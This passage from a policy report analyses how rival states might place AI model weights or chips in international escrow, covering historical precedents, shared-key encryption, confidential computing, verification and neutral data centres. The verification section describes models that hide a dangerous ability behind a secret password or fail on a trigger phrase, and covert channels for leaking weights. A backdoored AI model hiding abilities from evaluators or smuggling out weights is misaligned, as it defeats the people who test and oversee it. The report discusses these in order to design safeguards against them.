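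The UN registered about 3,500 Maoist weapons and later recognised some 19,600 people as Maoist fighters, or about one weapon for every five or six fighters. The low ratio led many Nepalis to suspect that the Maoists had kept weapons back, but it does not prove this, since a guerrilla force may be short of guns and the Maoists had a motive to exaggerate their numbers. When the UN left in January 2011, the weapons were still in their containers. The Nepalese army took control of the camps and weapons in 2012, as the state absorbed some of the former fighters into its army and paid most of the others to return to civilian life.

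### Iranian money and American hostages

The Algiers Accords of January 1981 most closely resemble the house sale that opened this account of escrow. Iranian militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Iran still held 52 Americans. The United States had frozen about $12 billion of Iranian assets. Each government wanted what the other held, but neither would hand over its part first. They also would not sign an agreement with each other, so both gave their commitments to Algeria, which issued them as its own declarations on 19 January.

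The declarations and the undertakings attached to them set out the exchange step by step:

1. The United States arranged the transfer of $7.955 billion in cash, securities and gold to an account at the Bank of England. The account was in the name of Algeria's central bank, which acted as escrow agent.
2. The Bank of England confirmed that it had the money, and Algeria's central bank informed both governments.
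3. Iran then had to let the 52 Americans leave.
4. Once Algeria certified that they had left Iran safely, its central bank told the Bank of England to release the money.

The agreement also allowed either government to withdraw before the hostages left. If Iran withdrew, the money would go back to the United States. If the United States withdrew, Iran would still have 72 hours to release the hostages and collect the money. Iran could collect only by releasing the hostages, and the United States could not take the money back while they were on their way to the airport.

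The hostages flew out on 20 January, and the Bank of England released the money the same day. Iran received only $2.87 billion of it directly. Another $3.667 billion paid off Iran's loans from groups of banks, and $1.418 billion stayed in escrow until Iran and the banks had settled other debts. In this report's terms, this was a conditional transfer, though the recipient's good conduct triggered it rather than a breach by the depositor.

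A second deposit lasted much longer. American companies had claims against Iran, and the accords created a tribunal in The Hague to decide them. To pay the tribunal's awards, $1 billion of Iran's remaining money went into a security account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank. Iran promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. It did so for about a decade and then stopped, and in 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had failed to meet this obligation. The money already in the account had paid American claimants reliably, but the promise to deposit more later failed, which is a warning for the growing deposits that Patell and Guest suggest.

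The accords also contain an American pledge not to intervene, politically or militarily, in Iran's internal affairs. This is the closest the accords come to a promise of restraint by a stronger state, and no deposit backed it. Unlike an exchange of prisoners for money, which can be over in a day, a promise not to intervene has no date on which a custodian could certify that it has been kept.

### Iranian uranium in Russia

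Iran itself gave up a valuable deposit on 28 December 2015, when a ship left for Russia with more than 11 tonnes of its enriched uranium. Iran received natural uranium in exchange. Its nuclear deal that July with the United States and five other powers had limited it to 300 kilograms of uranium at no more than 3.67 per cent enrichment. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent.

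John Kerry, the US Secretary of State, said that the shipment more than tripled the two to three months Iran would have needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The other powers lifted many of their sanctions in January 2016, after inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that Iran had taken this and other steps.

Iran's shipment of uranium to Russia under the nuclear deal was a swap, not a full escrow, because Russia had no duty to return the uranium if the deal collapsed. When the United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, Iran had complied but could not recover its uranium, and the United States had deposited nothing to lose. The deal provided for an automatic return of UN sanctions, but that penalty applied to Iran, not the United States.

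Iran replaced the uranium instead. It had kept its enrichment plants, several thousand working centrifuges and the people who ran them. It stayed within the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, exceeded the 300-kilogram limit in July 2019 and began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021. By June 2025 it had, by the IAEA's estimate, about 440 kilograms at that level, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Iran was therefore much closer to a bomb than before the shipment, even though the original uranium had never come back.

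After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer verify where the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was. Russia offered that month to take Iran's surplus uranium and turn it into reactor fuel. Such a transfer would be harder to agree on than the 2015 transfer. Inspectors would first have to find the uranium and confirm that they had all of it, and Iran would have to give up a major bargaining asset after the United States had abandoned the earlier deal.

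### How the deposits compare

The table compares the deposits on four properties that affect how well an escrow works.

| Deposit | Countable | Hard to copy | Slow to replace | Released by a visible event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in Turner's plan | Yes in storage, but not outside it | Yes, though the owner might hide others | No, three to four days to remount | No, the owner could withdraw them at will |
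| Guns in Bougainville and Nepal | Yes in containers, but nobody knew the total | Yes, though fighters could acquire others | No | Partly, since the UN or a political settlement decided |
| Money in the Algiers Accords | Yes, to the dollar | Yes | Not important in a one-day exchange | Yes, the hostages' departure |
| Iran's uranium | Yes, while inspectors had access | Yes | Months to years, depending on the plants left | Not applicable, since Russia kept it |

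The deposit was fairly easy to count in every case. Counting what the depositor still had was harder, and only the Algiers exchange avoided this problem altogether, because Iran wanted a particular sum regardless of how much other money the United States had. A state that wants to limit a rival's power also cares about what the rival keeps outside the store. The Bougainville arrangement could work with a poor count of what remained outside, but Turner's plan would have needed a better count as the number of ready warheads fell.

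None of the owners could keep a copy of what they deposited. They could only find substitutes, and how quickly they could do so depended on what they had been allowed to keep. The uranium Iran shipped out was slow to replace only while the limits on its enrichment held, so the shipment was worth much less without the rest of the deal.

The Algiers exchange was unusually easy to judge because everyone could see whether the 52 Americans had left Iran. Once they had, neither side could undo the exchange. In Bougainville, the UN's decision depended on its judgement of whether people felt secure. This worked because all the parties to the agreement had accepted the UN as the judge.

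## Depositing model weights under shared keys

A state that hands over a model's weights can keep a perfect copy, whereas Iran no longer had the uranium it shipped to Russia. If the state does keep a copy, it can still do everything it could before, whether the custodian locks up, returns or destroys the deposited one.

Weights are therefore useless as a bond, because a depositor that forfeits one copy still has others. They can still be used in a conditional transfer, where the rival wants the model and the depositor fears losing its monopoly. They could also serve as a lock, but only if the depositor has no readable copy elsewhere. Handing over a disk doesn't prove this, and neither does a promise that the other copies have been deleted.

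### Training a model inside a locked boundary

Locking model weights under shared keys could work if the depositor never had a readable copy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) describes components that two states could use to build such a system. Developers would train the model in a data centre whose hardware both states had inspected. Gateway machines would encrypt all data leaving the building under two keys, one from each state. Either state could copy the encrypted file freely, but reading it would require both keys.

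Each state would have a pair of keys, one that encrypts and one that decrypts. It would give the gateway only the encrypting key and keep the decrypting key at home, so a thief who broke into the gateway could not use the keys there to read files that had already left. The gateway would encrypt the weights first with the depositor's key and then with the rival's. If the rival later agreed to open the deposit, it would remove its outer layer and the depositor would then remove the inner one, so the rival would never see the model.

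Harack and colleagues designed this scheme for a short delay. The model would stay locked until a neutral data centre had tested it against agreed rules, and the other state would then release its key. If the tests raised questions, that state could withhold its key until the developer answered them. In the worst case, the developer would never get its model and would have to train it again. An escrow would use the same mechanism, but the rival would keep its key much longer, for as long as the promise of restraint had to last.

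The boundary has to be in place before training starts. Developers save snapshots of the unfinished weights during training, and a late snapshot is almost as good as the final model. If one is kept outside the boundary, the depositor can use it instead of the locked model. Even a sound lock would hold the depositor back only until it could train a replacement. This reconstitution time depends mainly on how many other chips the depositor has.

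Someone inside could also try to smuggle the weights out in small pieces. Harack and colleagues mention hiding them in data that looks like noise, such as the last digits of numbers or the timing of messages. Because the weights are so large, a slow channel would take a long time to leak them. If they fill one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, a hidden channel carrying a million bits a second would leak the whole model in about three months, but one carrying a thousand bits a second would take some 250 years. The two states could therefore restrict how much data leaves the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a similar limit to prevent secret training, in which a group of 128 chips has an outside connection fast enough for the text that a model writes but too slow for the data that chips exchange in training.

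### Splitting a key among several holders

If opening the deposit requires both states' keys, either state can block it forever, and a fire or a lost password could do the same by accident. Secret sharing avoids this by splitting a key into shares so that, for example, any two of three holders can recover it. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method, which relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one does not.

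The states would not have to split the weights themselves. They would encrypt the weights with a single key, in practice a number of up to 78 digits, and split that number. In a toy version, the key is 11 and all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. Somebody picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line

f(x) = 11 + 5x.

The key is the line's height at x = 0, and each holder gets the height at another point:

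- The depositor gets f(1) = 16.
- The rival gets f(2) = 21, which leaves a remainder of 4.
- The custodian gets f(3) = 26, which leaves a remainder of 9.

Suppose the depositor and the rival combine their shares. From x = 1 to x = 2 the line goes from 16 to 4, a change of −12, which equals 5 modulo 17. They subtract this slope from 16 to get the line's value at x = 0, which is 16 − 5 = 11. The other pairs can do the same.

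A single share reveals nothing about the key. The custodian knows that the line passes through 9 at x = 3, but exactly one slope fits each possible key from 0 to 16. A faster computer would not help the custodian guess the key, although it might help somebody attack the encryption on the weights.

The rival gives up its veto under this arrangement, because the depositor and the custodian can open the deposit without the rival's key. A rival that did not fully trust the custodian would insist on a lock that always needed its own key, and would accept the risk of losing that key.

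Whoever chooses the 11 and the 5 also knows the key, so a depositor who chose them could unlock the weights alone. To prevent this, hardware inside the boundary would have to generate the key and then erase it, or the parties would have to generate it jointly by a method that never reveals the whole key to any of them. The same risk arises when two holders combine their shares, because the computer that combines them could keep the key and the decrypted weights. If the weights are decrypted outside the boundary even once, they become as easy to copy as any other file.

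In 1993 the United States proposed splitting keys in this way within its own government for the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and a part of the Treasury would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that callers could evade this system without breaking the split, by using the chip's encryption while sending false versions of the data that investigators needed to find the right key. The government gave up on the chip within a few years. Both key holders also worked for the same president, so dividing the keys between them would have meant little to a foreign rival.

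### Using a model that neither side can take

A state is unlikely to lock away its best model if it can then no longer use it for medicine, science or business. Confidential computing, a feature of some modern chips, might let it do both by hiding data and programs from the machine's operator, even while they are in use. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a recent version, which protects a model's weights, its users' questions and its answers in memory and on the links between chips. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded, and anyone can check the signature remotely against the manufacturer's records.

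Two states could use these features to run a jointly locked model:

1. Both inspect and approve the program that will run the model, including any rules on which requests it may answer.
2. The chips load the program and send each state an attestation.
3. Each state checks the attestation and sends its share of the key, encrypted so that only those chips can read it.
4. The chips combine the shares, decrypt the weights in protected memory and start answering questions.
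5. After an agreed period the chips erase the key, and both states have to send their shares again.

Either state could then stop the model by withholding its share.

Confidential computing has become more practical for large models. Scher and Thiergart reported in late 2024 that Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time, whereas the Blackwell version covers systems of many chips. Its security against a state with physical access to the machine is much less reassuring. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's equivalent technology, explains that users have to trust the machine's host not to attack it physically. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its scope. So does *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes a way to attest to the properties of large models.

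Such attacks are a practical threat. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), researchers disclosed two in 2025 that let someone with access to a machine extract its secrets, and a full remedy requires changes to the processors themselves. Machines in tightly guarded buildings are safer because an attacker has to reach them first, which may be enough for a company renting computers from a large cloud provider. But in an escrow, the state hosting the machines might itself want to extract the weights, and it would have expert laboratories and years to work. For now, the two states would have to rely mainly on guards and inspections at a site that neither controls alone, with confidential computing as a second layer of protection.

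An attestation also depends on the company that made the chip. Nvidia and AMD are American, so if the United States were the depositor, China would have to believe that Washington had not obtained their signing keys or ordered them to approve a false attestation. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie suggest passing everything through two security processors, one from each bloc, and shutting the device down if their outputs differ. Even then, an attestation identifies the running program but does not show that it is free of mistakes, so both states would have to search it for flaws that the other might have planted.

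Even if the weights were perfectly secured, the depositor would still receive the model's answers. It could use them to train another model outside the secure boundary, a practice called distillation, which Harack and colleagues think could be very difficult to detect. Patell and Guest point out that technologies invented with AI remain available even if the AI does not. If the locked model has designed a missile interceptor, the depositor can build it without using the model again. The two states would therefore need to agree on which questions the model may answer. A narrow list would make the escrow more secure but give the depositor less reason to accept it.

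### Checking that the deposit is genuine

An encrypted model looks like random numbers, so a dishonest depositor could hand over random numbers or an outdated model instead. The custodian has to verify the deposit without being able to decrypt it.

The simplest check is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. A program turns the whole file into a short string of characters, and changing even one weight should produce a completely different string. Scher and Thiergart suggest that chips could compute and sign a model's fingerprint when developers train it, when evaluators test it and when customers use it. Matching fingerprints show that it is the same model each time, but not that the model is any good. Fingerprints are also awkward for models that change often, because a trivial update alters the string as much as a full replacement. Scher and Thiergart therefore also discuss secure version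 histories, which could show that one model is a slightly modified copy of another.

Harack and colleagues describe a way for a rival state to check which model a chip is running. The rival would send the chip a random problem that requires the model's weights, and the chip would have to solve it in about 50 milliseconds. Loading a different model into memory takes seconds at least, so a chip that was secretly running something else would answer too late. The rival could then confirm that the depositor's declared chips were running the deposited model and not a better one. Nobody has yet designed a suitable problem.

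The custodian has to test the model to learn whether it works. It could run the test inside confidential hardware, so that the evaluators don't see the weights and the depositor doesn't see the questions. The questions have to stay secret because a depositor that knew them could train a weak model to answer them.

Evaluators usually worry that a model is more capable than it appears. Harack and colleagues give the example of a model that reveals a dangerous ability only when someone enters a secret password. Hidden abilities are less of a problem for escrow, since a rival that may receive the model wants to know that it has at least a certain level of ability, and a good test result establishes that. But the depositor could supply a model that passes every test and then fails, or gives subtly bad advice, when a particular phrase or date appears. Testing can't rule this out, because the evaluators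 would have to guess the trigger.

The depositor also has reasons to fear the tests. In another example from Harack and colleagues, an evaluator checks whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern and so discovers a weakness in the depositor's forces. The depositor will want to see the questions first, but that would defeat the purpose of the test. The rivals might let assessors from neutral states see more than they let each other see. In the most extreme version that Harack and colleagues consider, human assessors would examine the secret material, report a single yes or no, and then live at an isolated site for years. The researchers think this would be unworkable in most cases.

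Training records provide a third kind of evidence. The custodian picks a few stretches of the recorded training run and reruns each from its starting snapshot. If each rerun produces the next recorded snapshot, and the last snapshot of the training run has the same fingerprint as the deposit, the model probably came from that run. It would be hard to fake a consistent record without doing much of the training. However, computers do not always repeat such calculations exactly, so the custodian has to tolerate small differences. It also needs a data centre that both states trust with the depositor's most valuable secrets.

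The records are also an unreliable measure of how much computation the depositor's chips have done. Scher and Thiergart describe a training run recorded as 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. An inspector who accepted this explanation without checking it could miss a secret second training run half the size of the first.

Together, these checks could give a custodian good evidence that it holds a real and capable model. They would not detect a better model that the depositor has trained elsewhere. To find one, inspectors would have to look for undeclared chips.

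### Releasing a copy to the rival

A conditional transfer doesn't require the weights to be locked away, because the depositor can keep using its own copy. The rival could store the encrypted weights from the beginning, with only the key in escrow. After a breach, the custodian would only have to send the key, which would take seconds, rather than an enormous file. The rival could practise with an older model beforehand to make sure it had the right chips and software.

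A depositor that broke its promise might attack the custodian at the same time to stop the key from getting out. Patell and Guest note that striking both the rival and the escrow at once is harder than striking the rival alone. Secret sharing can make it harder still. Suppose nine countries hold shares and any five can release the key. The depositor then has to disable or intimidate five of them to prevent a release. If any three could release it, the depositor would have to stop seven. But three holders that were corrupt, mistaken or under pressure from the rival could then hand over the model when no breach had happened. Nobody could undo that, since the rival would keep its copy.

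Aarne and Petrie consider a more automatic form of sharing, in which a leader's chips would not run a new model until the leader had shared it with certain other states. They find this technically difficult without a trusted third party that acts somewhat like an escrow provider, probably because a chip cannot independently check what happens outside it. The chip could require a signed receipt from the recipient, but then the recipient could block the leader's model by refusing to sign. If the chip accepted proof of sending instead, the leader could send a useless file. Cryptographers call this the fair exchange problem and have shown that two parties who distrust each other cannot fully solve it without help. A third party can receive the model, check it, and confirm to both sides that it will pass the model on.

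For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think states would more likely simply expect one another to share leading models and enforce this by ordinary political means. The leader could even charge a market price.

A state could also deposit the methods behind a model. Harack and colleagues call one such arrangement "algorithmic escrow". Developers would register fingerprints of their training code, and an agreement would require them to publish the code after a few years or once they wanted to train a very large model. The fingerprint would prove that they had published the right code, but nobody could reconstruct the code from it, so a state that expected to dominate its rivals could refuse to publish. To prevent this, a custodian would need to hold the code itself, which would create a risk of theft.

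### Theft and misuse of the stored copy

Every deposited copy is another target for thieves, and the rival has the strongest motive to steal it. Harack and colleagues cite RAND Corporation research finding that few institutions, if any, could withstand a sustained attack by the most capable states. They add that no civilian AI data centre was believed to be secure against a serious attack from one. An international custodian with a small staff would probably do no better at first.

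Aarne and Petrie observe that breaking rules on training would require tampering with many chips, but extracting a powerful model might require compromising only one device. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has the weights can then cheaply undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

A custodian country that held the best model in the world and had enough chips may also be tempted to run it for its own benefit or sell access. Splitting the key reduces this danger, as does choosing a custodian with few chips. Scher and Thiergart also mention encrypting weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them. This could limit what a rival does with a released model, but they doubt that those chips would be secure enough.

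Another safeguard is to destroy the deposit before a thief can take it. For a neutral data centre, Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device that can store data. This right would suit a lock, since wiping the weights would give neither state an advantage, but it would ruin a conditional transfer, because the depositor would wipe the rival's copy just before breaking its promise. The custodian could keep spare copies in other countries, but would then have more sites to guard.

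A thief who gets only the encrypted weights can store them and hope to break the encryption later. Advanced AI may make the encryption easier to break, but the model will have lost most of its value if breaking it takes more than a year or two.

### How quickly deposited weights lose their value

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give a rough idea of how long a leading model stays ahead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days they took to match the best proprietary models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag at 4.4 months and quoted an average of about four months from the research institute Epoch AI. The gap is wider in some fields that matter for security. Epoch AI's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*,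 found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks performed as well as the best proprietary models had six to seven months earlier.

At this pace, a rival that received a year-old model after a breach would gain only what it could already have downloaded for free. Mozilla's figures imply that the length of the tasks closed models can complete, measured by the time a person needs to do them, doubles about every five and a half months. After a year in escrow, a model would therefore handle tasks less than a quarter as long as the leader's newest model could. After two years, it would handle tasks about one-twentieth as long.

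These comparisons may exaggerate how fast a deposit would age, because they cover only models that companies have released. A government could keep its best model secret for longer. Developers of open-weight models can also learn from the leading models' answers, which they could not do if those models were in a locked building. But if AI begins to speed up its own development, a deposit could become obsolete in weeks.

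To remain effective, a lock would have to cover the data centres where the leading state trains each new model, which hold most of its best chips.

A conditional transfer needs regular updates. With a doubling time of five and a half months and a new deposit every six months, the rival's copy would be behind by a factor of about two just before each update. Monthly deposits would keep the gap below 15 per cent, but the custodian would have to test a new model every month. A missed update could be a warning to the rival, but many delays would be innocent, since a new model might have failed a test or needed another week of work.

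## Placing AI chips on neutral ground

Chips suit a bond better than weights do, because a state that ships a chip abroad no longer has it at home, while a state that hands over weights can keep a copy. Unlike money in a frozen account, chips held abroad can still be useful to their owner, who can send them work over a network. A state that AI had made rich would still need chips, since much of its economy would run on them.

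Patell and Guest came up with their bond of chips while looking for a deposit that the United States could leave in escrow indefinitely. If the deposit were due back on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then and attack the next day. It has less need of a return date for chips, because it can keep using them while they are in escrow. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that could house the chips.

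### How a neutral data centre would work

A third country or an international institution would control the neutral data centre, and both rivals would inspect and monitor it. In the design by Harack and colleagues, nothing goes in or out in normal operation unless both rivals agree. Its main purpose would be to check whether states were obeying an AI agreement, but the researchers suggest that states could also pool large amounts of compute there to train and run models.

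Ideally, inspectors from both sides would follow the construction. The states could instead convert an existing building, but inspectors would have to examine every inch of it, which might use up much of the saving. Inspectors would compare the building with its plans, identify the hardware and check how the machines connect to each other. Seals, cameras, microphones and vibration sensors would then reveal tampering without revealing what the chips were calculating. After these initial checks, inspectors would return at random times, when either side demanded a check, and whenever the operator wanted to replace or rearrange hardware.

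Monitoring the replacement of failed chips could alone keep inspectors at a large deposit busy all year. If the site held 4 million chips and 5 per cent of them failed each year, technicians would replace about 550 a day, and each repair would give them a chance to plant a hidden device. Operators might leave dead chips in place if they could prove that the chips were off. Harack and colleagues say that someone still needs to work out how much efficiency a data centre would lose if inspectors attended every repair.

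The owner could send encrypted work to the site over a network. For greater security, the site could have no outside connection, and couriers would bring the encrypted files and deliver the decryption keys separately. Using couriers might suit a training run that lasts for months, but not a service that answers users' questions all day.

A bond would probably need less intrusive checks than the shared keys described for weights, though this is an inference from the design. In a bond, the rival only has to know that the chips are still there and still work. It doesn't have to approve what leaves the building, as it does in a lock, so the owner could encrypt its results with its own key alone.

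Harack and colleagues propose using the site as a commitment. A state that left the agreement would have to leave some of its compute behind. They suggest that states might gradually raise the amount of compute they keep on neutral territory, in step with one another. They think construction could start right away, apart from the unsolved problem of securing such a site.

### What a state would lose by leaving

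Suppose a state has 10 million AI chips and places 4 million of them abroad. Ten million is about the right scale for the United States. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world total was then just over 15 million H100-equivalents, which would give those companies about 11 million. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a chip five times as fast counts as five H100-equivalents.

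Suppose also that a training run takes 90 days on all 10 million chips. If the state breaks the agreement and loses the 4 million abroad, the same run takes 90 × 10/6 = 150 days on the 6 million at home, which gives the rival two extra months.

This calculation assumes that the state would have used all its chips for the training run. It might instead use its chips at home for training and the ones abroad for civilian work. Losing the chips abroad would then hurt its businesses and hospitals without delaying the run. The state could also buy replacements. If it was adding 10 million chips a year at a steady pace, it would replace the lost chips in less than five months. If the new chips joined the run as they arrived, the run would take about 118 days instead of 150.

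The deposit also has to be worth more to the state than domination. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), puts the price of 16 H100s in mid-2025 at around $500,000. At that price, 4 million H100s would cost about $125 billion, or roughly 0.4 per cent of annual American GDP. A government that expected to dominate its rivals would hardly give up that chance to keep $125 billion worth of chips. But the purchase price may understate the loss. If AI systems did much of a country's work, losing two-fifths of its chips could be a severe economic shock, and each chip would become more valuable as models improved. This partly answers the power shift problem, though neither Patell and Guest nor Harack and colleagues quantify the loss.

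### How the deposit ages

A deposit of chips matters less as its owner buys more. If the state doubles its total to 20 million in a year and keeps all the new chips at home, the deposited share falls from 40 to 20 per cent. World AI computing capacity has grown faster than that, by 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson of Epoch AI in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. The table applies both rates to the example.

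| Situation | Total chips | Chips abroad | Share abroad | Original run with all chips | Original run after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 million | 4 million | 40% | 90 days | 150 days |
| A year later, total doubled, all growth at home | 20 million | 4 million | 20% | 45 days | 56 days |
| A year later, total up 3.3-fold, all growth at home | 33 million | 4 million | 12% | 27 days | 31 days |
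| A year later, total up 3.3-fold, four in ten new chips abroad | 33 million | 13.2 million | 40% | 27 days | 45 days |

At the faster rate, a state that never topped up its deposit would lose only about four days by leaving after a year. Sending four of every ten new chips abroad would keep the share at 40 per cent, but even then the state could leave and finish a run in 45 days that used to take 90. Topping up preserves the relative loss from leaving but doesn't stop the state from becoming more powerful, so a rival that fears a particular capability, such as the design of a missile defence, would need some other protection.

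The age of the chips matters as well as their number. The Decoder reports that by January 2026 the H100 accounted for less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the newer B300 for most of it. If an agreement only counted chips, a depositor could send the ones it was about to retire. Counting H100-equivalents would be better, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases that measure on how many simple operations a chip is rated to perform per second. A chip could score well and still have too little memory or too slow a connection to be useful for large models. An agreement could instead require each shipment abroad to contain the same mix of chips that the state was installing at home.

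If the two states raise their deposits in step, they must still choose between depositing equal shares of their chips and depositing equal numbers. Suppose the leader has 10 million chips, the rival has 2.5 million, and both deposit 40 per cent. If the leader breaks the agreement and the rival gets its own chips back, the leader still has 6 million against the rival's 2.5 million. The leader would have to deposit 7.5 million, three-quarters of its chips, for the two to be level after a breach. If they deposited equal numbers, the rival would run out of chips when the leader had deposited only a quarter of its own. Equal shares therefore seem easier to negotiate, but a rival that wants real protection would ask the leader to deposit a larger share.

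### What the host could learn

A host country would control the ground around the site even if it had no right to enter. Harack and colleagues point out that it could restrict which people and equipment reached the building and monitor the signals coming out. Encryption would hide the content of the work, but someone with physical access might defeat it. Measuring a single chip's power use a thousand times a second can also leak data, even if the chip uses confidential computing. The building's total power use is much safer to share, but it would still show roughly how much computing the owner was doing and might help an observer work out what kind.

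A state that deposited chips on neutral ground would probably not use them for weapons design or codebreaking, and it would hesitate to run an unreleased model on them. It would be more willing to use them for commercial services and ordinary science. This would make the deposit safer for the state but less useful as a restraint, because the state could give up the civilian work and continue its military projects at home.

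Harack and colleagues sketch a way of separating AI development from military use that could help if both states thought developing new models mattered more to the balance of power than running existing ones. Each would develop its models in large data centres at known locations and run its military models in containers that it could move and hide. If the agreement collapsed, each state's development would be at risk, but its armed forces would keep the AI they already had, so neither would gain as much by striking first. For escrow, this suggests depositing the chips that train new models. The depositor would then have to send its most valuable secrets abroad, and its willingness to do so would depend on how well it thought the site could protect them.

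### American chips that are already abroad

Companies routinely use other companies' chips remotely. OpenAI, for example, relies on rented computing capacity, which in 2026 comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. The draft treaty on superintelligence would move small groups of chips into larger, monitored data centres while their owners went on using them remotely. It describes this as not too onerous, because cloud computing already works this way. But a state with chips in escrow could not count on having a court to turn to if something went wrong, as an American company does when it rents from another American company.

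The Gulf states offer a closer comparison. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The U.S. and UAE governments agreed on a framework for the campus, and the Emirati company G42 leads the project with American partners. By October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, G42 was planning a 1-gigawatt cluster there and expected the first 200 megawatts to operate within the year.

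The Decoder's figures imply about 1.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. The 4 million chips in the example would need about 2.7 gigawatts, which the full campus could supply. The first 200 megawatts would power only about 300,000 chips. If the deposit had to grow to 13.2 million in a year, it would need almost 9 gigawatts, though newer chips would reduce this somewhat. Enough electricity could be harder to find in a neutral country than the chips themselves.

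Export rules have been easier to change. In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licences for AI chips that G42 and American companies such as Amazon, Apple and xAI use in the UAE (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). But the UAE is a friendly government that had already agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, 2026, *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). China would therefore have little reason to trust the UAE with an American deposit.

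It also matters who owns the chips. The Saudi company Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, planned another 84 megawatts of AI computing in October 2026. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts were for an unnamed American customer. If that customer only rents the chips, it could lose access to them but not property. Either loss might be enough for a bond, as long as the customer could not quickly rent the same capacity elsewhere.

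The war with Iran showed that a third party could destroy chips held in escrow. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE directly, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon expected a long recovery. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes outages that affected banking and payments. A similar attack on an escrow site could take a depositor's chips even if it had kept its word. It would also remove the depositor's incentive to keep its word afterwards, because it would have no chips left to forfeit.

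Cornwell and colleagues report that the UAE's campus will probably become a network of data centres across the country instead, and that the authorities are considering air defences and underground buildings. A neutral site for an escrow might need similar protection. Spreading out the chips would give inspectors more buildings to watch, and if the depositor supplied the air defences, its soldiers would be guarding chips that it was supposed to be unable to take back.

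### Each rival hosting the other's chips

Instead of relying on a neutral host, each rival could hold some of the other's chips, much as rulers once exchanged hostages. This is an inference from Schelling's work and from what Harack and colleagues write about host countries. Each state could be fairly sure that it could act after a breach, because the other's chips would be on its own territory and it would not have to persuade a small neutral country to defy a great power.

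The arrangement works less well if the host can use the chips it seizes. Suppose that each state sends the other 1 million equivalent chips. If the agreement collapses and both seize the chips they host, each ends up with as many as before, so neither loses anything by breaking its word. If each state instead sends the same percentage of its chips, a collapse favours the state that started with fewer. Suppose that the leader has 10 million chips, the rival has 2.5 million and each sends 40 per cent. The leader then hosts 1 million and the rival hosts 4 million. If both seize these chips, the leader ends up with 7 million and the rival with 5.5 million. The leader's advantage falls from 4:1 to less than 1.3:1, which gives the rival a strong reason to provoke a collapse.

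Mutual hosting would therefore work as a bond only if the chips became useless when seized. Harack and colleagues mention hardware that stops working when removed from a secure facility, and compare it to the locks on nuclear weapons. With such hardware, if the arrangement in the last example collapsed, the states would be left with 6 million and 1.5 million working chips. The leader would still have four times as many as its rival, but both would have fewer than before.

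Each host would also be the state with the most to gain from spying on the chips, and it would have its best engineers nearby. The depositor would therefore be even more reluctant to send sensitive work there than to a neutral country. The United States would also be shipping China millions of its best AI chips, after spending years trying to keep them out of the country.

### Storing parts and tools instead of chips

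A depositor might prefer to keep its chips at home and hand over something the chips need. The possibilities below are inferences from how the hardware works.

In a large training run, many thousands of chips constantly exchange results through switches and optical cables. A state could put the switches and cables in escrow and keep the chips. Nvidia sells rack-sized machines in which 72 chips work together, so each rack could still run a large model for most everyday uses, such as helping doctors or engineers. But the state could not easily join thousands of racks to train a new model. This arrangement would not expose any of the state's work to a foreign host.

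Depositing fast networking equipment may not restrain a state for long. Several companies make this equipment, and a state could buy or build more of it much sooner than it could replace millions of chips. It might not even need replacements. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that developers will learn to train large models across many separate sites with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, a state could train models over slow connections, and depositing the fast ones would do little to restrain it.

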